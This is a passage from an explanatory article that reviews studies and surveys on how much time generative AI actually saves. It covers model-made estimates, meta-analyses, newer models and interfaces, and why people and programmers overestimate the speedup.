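Both kinds of task were ordinary work for the consultants, and neither included a warning that AI would get it wrong. The researchers call this uneven pattern a "jagged technological frontier". In the formula, one kind of task has a higher p than the other, which people may not know in advance.

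### When a model estimates the time

The largest collections of figures on individual tasks are AI models' estimates. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI made tasks about 80% faster.

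The estimated time savings are about 95% for compiling information from reports, 87% for writing invoices, memos and similar documents, and 56% for hardware problems. The estimate for checking diagnostic images is only 20%, probably because experts can already do that quickly. This ranking supports the idea that AI saves the most time when it replaces a lot of reading and writing.

The size of the savings is much less reliable, because the conversations don't show what people did afterwards, such as checking the answer or redoing the task. A 90-minute task that becomes 80% faster takes 18 minutes with AI. In Patwardhan and colleagues' data, reviewing a model's work took 27% as long as doing the task, which would add 24 minutes here and cut the saving to 53%. If one attempt in three also failed and the person had to start again by hand, the average total would rise to 72 minutes and the saving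 would fall to 20%. These assumptions are probably too pessimistic for many chats, in which people read the answer as they go and correct small mistakes.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's ranking of the tasks had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, slightly below the programmers' 0.50, although Claude saw only each task's title and description. But Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. This is a particular problem near the break-even length, where an overestimate can make a slowdown look like a time saving.

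In January 2026, Anthropic published new estimates, again by Claude, suggesting that AI speeds up complex requests more than simple ones. Claude estimated that AI made tasks 9 times as fast if understanding the request took a high-school education, and 12 times as fast if it took a college degree. At those rates, an hour's work would take 6.7 minutes in the first case and 5 in the second, so 1.7 extra minutes of checking on the college-level task would erase the difference. Claude also judged that it succeeded on 66% of the college-level tasks, compared with 70% of those that needed less than a high-school education.

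Some estimates rely on even less observation. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) had a model play a worker in a simulated interview, break a job into steps and estimate how many minutes a chatbot would save on each. In one example, the model estimated that a chatbot would cut ten minutes from a programmer's 30-minute step, but no programmer did the step with or without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate only how long the work would take without AI.

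### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether the effect of AI differs between kinds of work. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity*, combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, of which nine measured completion time and the rest counted output. They express each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary. The average gain was 0.33, but it depended heavily on where people worked:

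| Setting | Gain with AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 |
| Companies | 0.19, could be chance |
| Open-source projects | 0.01, could be chance |

Task length alone would suggest the opposite, since laboratory tasks are usually shorter. They are also more self-contained, and people don't have to fit their work into an existing project. The setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies. Whether participants were students or experienced programmers made no reliable difference, though Maier and colleagues had so few studies that they could easily have missed one.

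Coupé and Wu looked at a wider range of work, including customer support, advertising and office tasks. They estimate from 45 studies that AI raises productivity by about 17% on average. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, and one correction for this lowers the estimate to 7.4%, while another leaves it at 17%. The average also combines speed and quality, so it can't be converted directly into time saved. If the whole 17% gain were in speed, each task would take about 15% less time.

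Savings across a whole working week are smaller, because people use AI for only some of their work. Korean workers who had used AI in the previous week reported a 3.8% reduction in their working time. A May 2026 review of surveys from several countries, the ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), also puts workers' reported savings at a few per cent of their hours. (The ILO is the United Nations' labour agency.)

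### What newer models and interfaces change

#### Fewer failures

Better models fail less often, which reduces repair time. To measure the time saved, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use either one of 13 chatbots or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. People took about 8% less time for each year newer the model was, which is a little over a minute on a task that takes 15 minutes with AI.

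The improvement was about 11% a year on analysis and writing. On tasks that also involved other software, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, it was about 5% and could be due to chance. The chatbots in this experiment could only exchange text, so people had to operate the software themselves. Current agents can do some of that work, so the difference may be smaller now.

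Merali also found that people didn't make full use of better models. On the analysis and writing tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 when working alone, but people working with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse. If so, some of their editing time was wasted. But people may instead have left out instructions that the models were given when working alone.

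These models date from 2025 or earlier. METR's November 2026 trial found a much larger improvement, 45%, between two newer models on a task where an agent could test its work and try again. When no such test is available, people still have to judge the result themselves, so a lower failure rate may save them less time.

In Maier and colleagues' data, the average gain did not grow as they added newer studies, up to 2025. The tasks and programmers also changed from one study to the next, so this doesn't show that better models save no time. Merali's experiment is better evidence on this point because people with different models did the same tasks.

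#### Longer waits

Newer models can also take much longer to answer, especially when they first reason at length or search the web. In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o replied to participants in about three seconds. On the everyday research requests that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged five and a half minutes and Opus 5.5 about seven.

Adding a seven-minute wait to the line for short tasks would raise the break-even length from 80 seconds to nearly 15 minutes for someone who waits for the answer. For someone who does something else meanwhile, the break-even length in attention time stays close to 80 seconds. A simple question shouldn't need seven minutes, so the time lost depends partly on whether the person or the software chooses a fast model.

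#### Less prompting

A tool that already has access to the document, conversation or screen needs a shorter request. If this halved the fixed 41 seconds in the line for short tasks, the break-even length would fall to about 40 seconds. The AI scribe in the 2026 Wisconsin trial saved doctors time, and it needed no written request because it worked from the visit itself. In Allu and Kagan's 2026 event search, a newer model didn't reliably speed up the chat, so a better interface would probably have helped people more.

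In a large office trial, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) also tested AI inside software that people already used. Some of the 7,137 workers, at 66 companies, were randomly given an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, or 24 minutes less per working day. This can't be compared directly with the 13 seconds that Copilot saved on one email in the UK government's timed test, because the weekly total includes reading emails as well as writing them, and people may also have dealt with fewer emails.

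A tool that offers help without a prompt, like the one that drafted doctors' replies in San Diego, may not save time either, because it also gives people something to read on tasks where they didn't need help.

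## Whether people can tell which tasks AI will speed up

People decide for themselves when to ask an ordinary chatbot for help, so they could avoid the slowdowns if they knew in advance which tasks AI speeds up. On short tasks, they expect AI to save far more time than it does, although they seem to have some idea of where it helps most.

### Expected and measured savings

Yu and colleagues showed descriptions of their 24 short tasks to 600 people, who estimated the time and effort each task would take without doing it. Everyone estimated both working alone and working with help. The helper was AI for some people and, for others, another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. The table compares the estimates about AI with the results of the timed experiment. Effort is on a seven-point scale.

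| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People judged their own speed well, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. AI delivered 69% of the expected saving in effort and only 13% of the expected saving in time. Yu and colleagues call the error about time the speedup illusion, which they define as

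expected t_H − expected t_A > t_H − t_A

People expected the whole task to take 43.3 seconds, but others spent 48.7 seconds on prompting alone. The average task would have taken longer than expected even if the answer had appeared instantly and needed no reading. People probably spent part of the prompting time reading the task, but a good estimate would have included that too.

People also expected AI to save time on the easy tasks, but it added ten seconds. It isn't clear whether they misjudged easy or difficult tasks more, because the researchers' statistical model for that comparison assumes the gap between expected and actual savings is the same for both.

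Yu and colleagues asked 401 people for similar estimates in their companion study. The respondents expected AI to speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but only three became reliably faster. On the logic problem about the pot of water, they expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added almost two.

People expected a human helper to save them much less time, only 10.8 seconds per task in the main study, so they aren't equally optimistic about every kind of help. But nobody did the tasks with a human helper, so that estimate could be wrong too. Expecting more from a chatbot is also reasonable, since it can write a paragraph in seconds.

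### When people choose to use AI

In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, 498 people each did four of the tasks and could use the chatbot whenever they liked. They used it on 38% of the easy tasks and 57% of the difficult ones, whereas the people who only read the descriptions had preferred AI for 20% and 46%. Almost none of those readers had wanted AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who got this task used it.

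Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted AI use. The first group chose between doing the task "independently" and "with the help of an AI model", but in the experiment a single prompt counted as using AI. Someone who thought of "relish" and then checked it with the chatbot would count as a user even if they preferred to work independently. The chat window was also just below the answer box, which made it easy to try out of curiosity. Because the two groups were mostly different people, the figures can't show how well any one person predicted their own behaviour.

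The choices weren't random, though. People used AI more on the difficult tasks, which included five of the six that it reliably sped up.

#### How one use leads to the next

Using AI makes people more likely to use it again, at least for a few minutes. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned another 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do them alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% of those who had started alone. Starting alone didn't reduce AI use compared with the questionnaire group, so the difference seems to come from the practice with AI.

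It made no difference whether the first two tasks were easy or difficult. If people had been learning where AI saves time, two difficult tasks should have encouraged them more than two easy ones. Habit is a simpler explanation, or people may just have become familiar with the chat window. The later tasks followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

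Afterwards, participants generally agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. This judgment was more accurate than the estimates people made from descriptions. Participants who had started with AI agreed slightly less, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale.

#### Why the users' slower times prove little

On the later tasks, people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than people who worked alone. They may have chosen AI when the task was already going badly, so we can't conclude from this difference that AI slowed them down, although Yu and colleagues treat it as evidence that AI can backfire.

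Adjusting for how fast each person generally works doesn't solve this, because the same person can know one answer and get stuck on the next. The bias could also go in the opposite direction. If the people who chose AI were mostly quick typists, then without AI they would have finished sooner than the others, so AI slowed them down by more than seven seconds.

### Programmers' forecasts

Experienced programmers misjudged AI's effect on much longer tasks. In the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A job that takes two hours without AI would take about 91 minutes with the speedup they expected, but about 143 minutes with the slowdown the trial measured.

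Outside experts were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would reduce task time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The programmers knew which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. This doesn't show that they knew which tasks AI would shorten, because a programmer could also get a high correlation by estimating the unaided times well and subtracting a quarter from each.

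To test whether people can tell which tasks AI will speed up, researchers have to compare the time people expect to save with the time they actually save. A reanalysis of METR's late-2025 trial comes closest to this, and it found that AI shortened tasks more when programmers had expected to save at least an hour. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that programmers may rank tasks correctly even when they overestimate the time saved.

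METR's explanation for the small speedup in that trial similarly depends on the programmers being at least partly right about where AI saves time. Otherwise, the tasks they held back would not make the measured speedup too low.

Correctly ranking jobs by how much time AI saves is enough to decide which of two jobs to give to AI, but not whether to use AI at all. Suppose someone expects AI to save 60, 40 and 20 minutes on three jobs, and every estimate is 45 minutes too high. AI actually saves 15 minutes on the first job and adds 5 and 25 minutes to the others. This person ranked the jobs correctly but would lose 15 minutes overall by using AI for all three.

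A wrong estimate of how much time AI saves can also become accurate because the tools improve, even if people's judgement doesn't. Among programmers who returned for the second trial, AI reduced completion time by 18%, close to the 20% that participants in the first trial had wrongly believed it saved them. The 18% figure is imprecise, so this match is tentative.

### Why people expect too much

One explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. In their companion study, Yu and colleagues point out that a task can feel effortless with AI even when it takes a while, since the person only writes a request and waits. Earlier research found that mental workload affects how people estimate time.

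The estimates in the main study only partly fit this explanation. People overestimated the effort of doing the tasks alone by 13%, so if they had judged time by effort, they should have overestimated the time alone by a similar proportion. They overestimated it by only about 6%, which could be due to chance. Their large error was in estimating how long the tasks would take with AI, even though they estimated the effort with AI almost perfectly.

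The other explanation is that AI-assisted work is hard to picture. People have added numbers and written thank-you notes all their lives, so they know roughly how long these take. They have much less experience doing the same tasks with a chatbot, and may imagine the finished answer but not the typing and reading. This explanation fits the time estimates better, because people accurately estimated how long the tasks would take alone but greatly underestimated how long they would take with AI.

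Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to be the whole problem, however, because practice does little to correct people's optimism. In the companion study, people who used AI often were no less optimistic than others. After many hours of work with AI, the programmers in the 2025 trial lowered their estimate of the speedup only from 24% to 20%.

Practice may teach people so little because they rarely see how long the same task takes both with and without AI. Someone who writes a review with AI in 90 seconds never finds out whether it would have taken 60 or 180 seconds alone. Yu and colleagues hid the timer in their experiments, so participants didn't even see how long they had taken. The programmers recorded their times but did each task only once, either with AI or without it.

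In both of Yu and colleagues' studies, people who dislike thinking hard expected AI to save them more time, perhaps because they have more reason to hope that help will be quick. In the main study, they expected to save about five seconds more for each point of dislike on a five-point scale, which explains only a small part of the 48-second error.

### Saving effort instead of time

People can reasonably use AI even when it saves no time, because it can make work less tiring. A programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Most programmers in the first trial kept using their AI editor afterwards, and Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because the programmers misjudged their speed.

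METR's 2026 survey of technical workers also asked what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and an AI model estimated the salaries, but it suggests that people value the tools highly. The reason may be speed, ease, better results or all of these.

Effort is a less convincing explanation for the choices on short tasks. When Yu and colleagues asked participants why they had used AI or worked alone, people in both groups often said their choice was faster. At least some AI users were therefore trying to save time, and those with easy tasks probably lost it. Saving effort is a more convincing reason to use AI when people know it will take them longer.

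People can distinguish between being satisfied with AI assistance and saving time with it when asked about each separately. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of programmers at one company, respondents were highly satisfied with AI coding assistants but reported relatively modest time savings.

### Reading surveys of time saved

Someone who reports that AI saves them an hour a day may be right, but they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. UK civil servants, for instance, recorded data analysis in their diaries as one of the tasks where Copilot saved the most time, but in the small timed test, people took longer to analyse data with it.

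Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund reviewed 45 studies of AI coding tools and found that positive effects were more common when researchers asked for opinions than when they used objective measures. Part of the problem is how survey questions are worded. Someone who disagrees with the statement that AI improves their productivity may mean that it makes no difference or that it slows them down. Researchers can't tell which from the answer, so they can miss slowdowns.

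A large reported speedup can also be true but misleading. In an example based on one from METR, someone uses AI to build a small website in 4 hours of a 40-hour week. The website would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours of work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the person can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is worth very little.

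METR therefore asked its 349 respondents about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the three questions about value. Two of the value questions should have given about the same result but didn't, so the wording affected the answers. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

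Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Programmers in the trial from the same period believed something similar, that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which means 1.25 times the output per hour, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and work, so its figure could still be right, but agreement between two sets of self-reports doesn't show that either is accurate.

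METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 result, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well.

Self-reported savings can change quickly too. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes surveys by the software company Atlassian in which the share of programmers who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved over that time, so the real savings probably didn't fall that much. The two surveys may have reached different people, or programmers may have started comparing their work with their AI-assisted work from a year earlier instead of with work done by hand.

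Subtracting a fixed amount does not reliably correct these errors. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that timed people and also asked them how much time they had saved. Their average error was about 40 percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from a reported 10% saving on emails would turn it into a 30% slowdown, for which there is no evidence.

METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers can compare the output of a whole team, which may help them judge how much AI adds. But they don't see most of the time spent on prompting and checking. In the 2025 trial, the outside experts' estimates were also less accurate than the programmers'.
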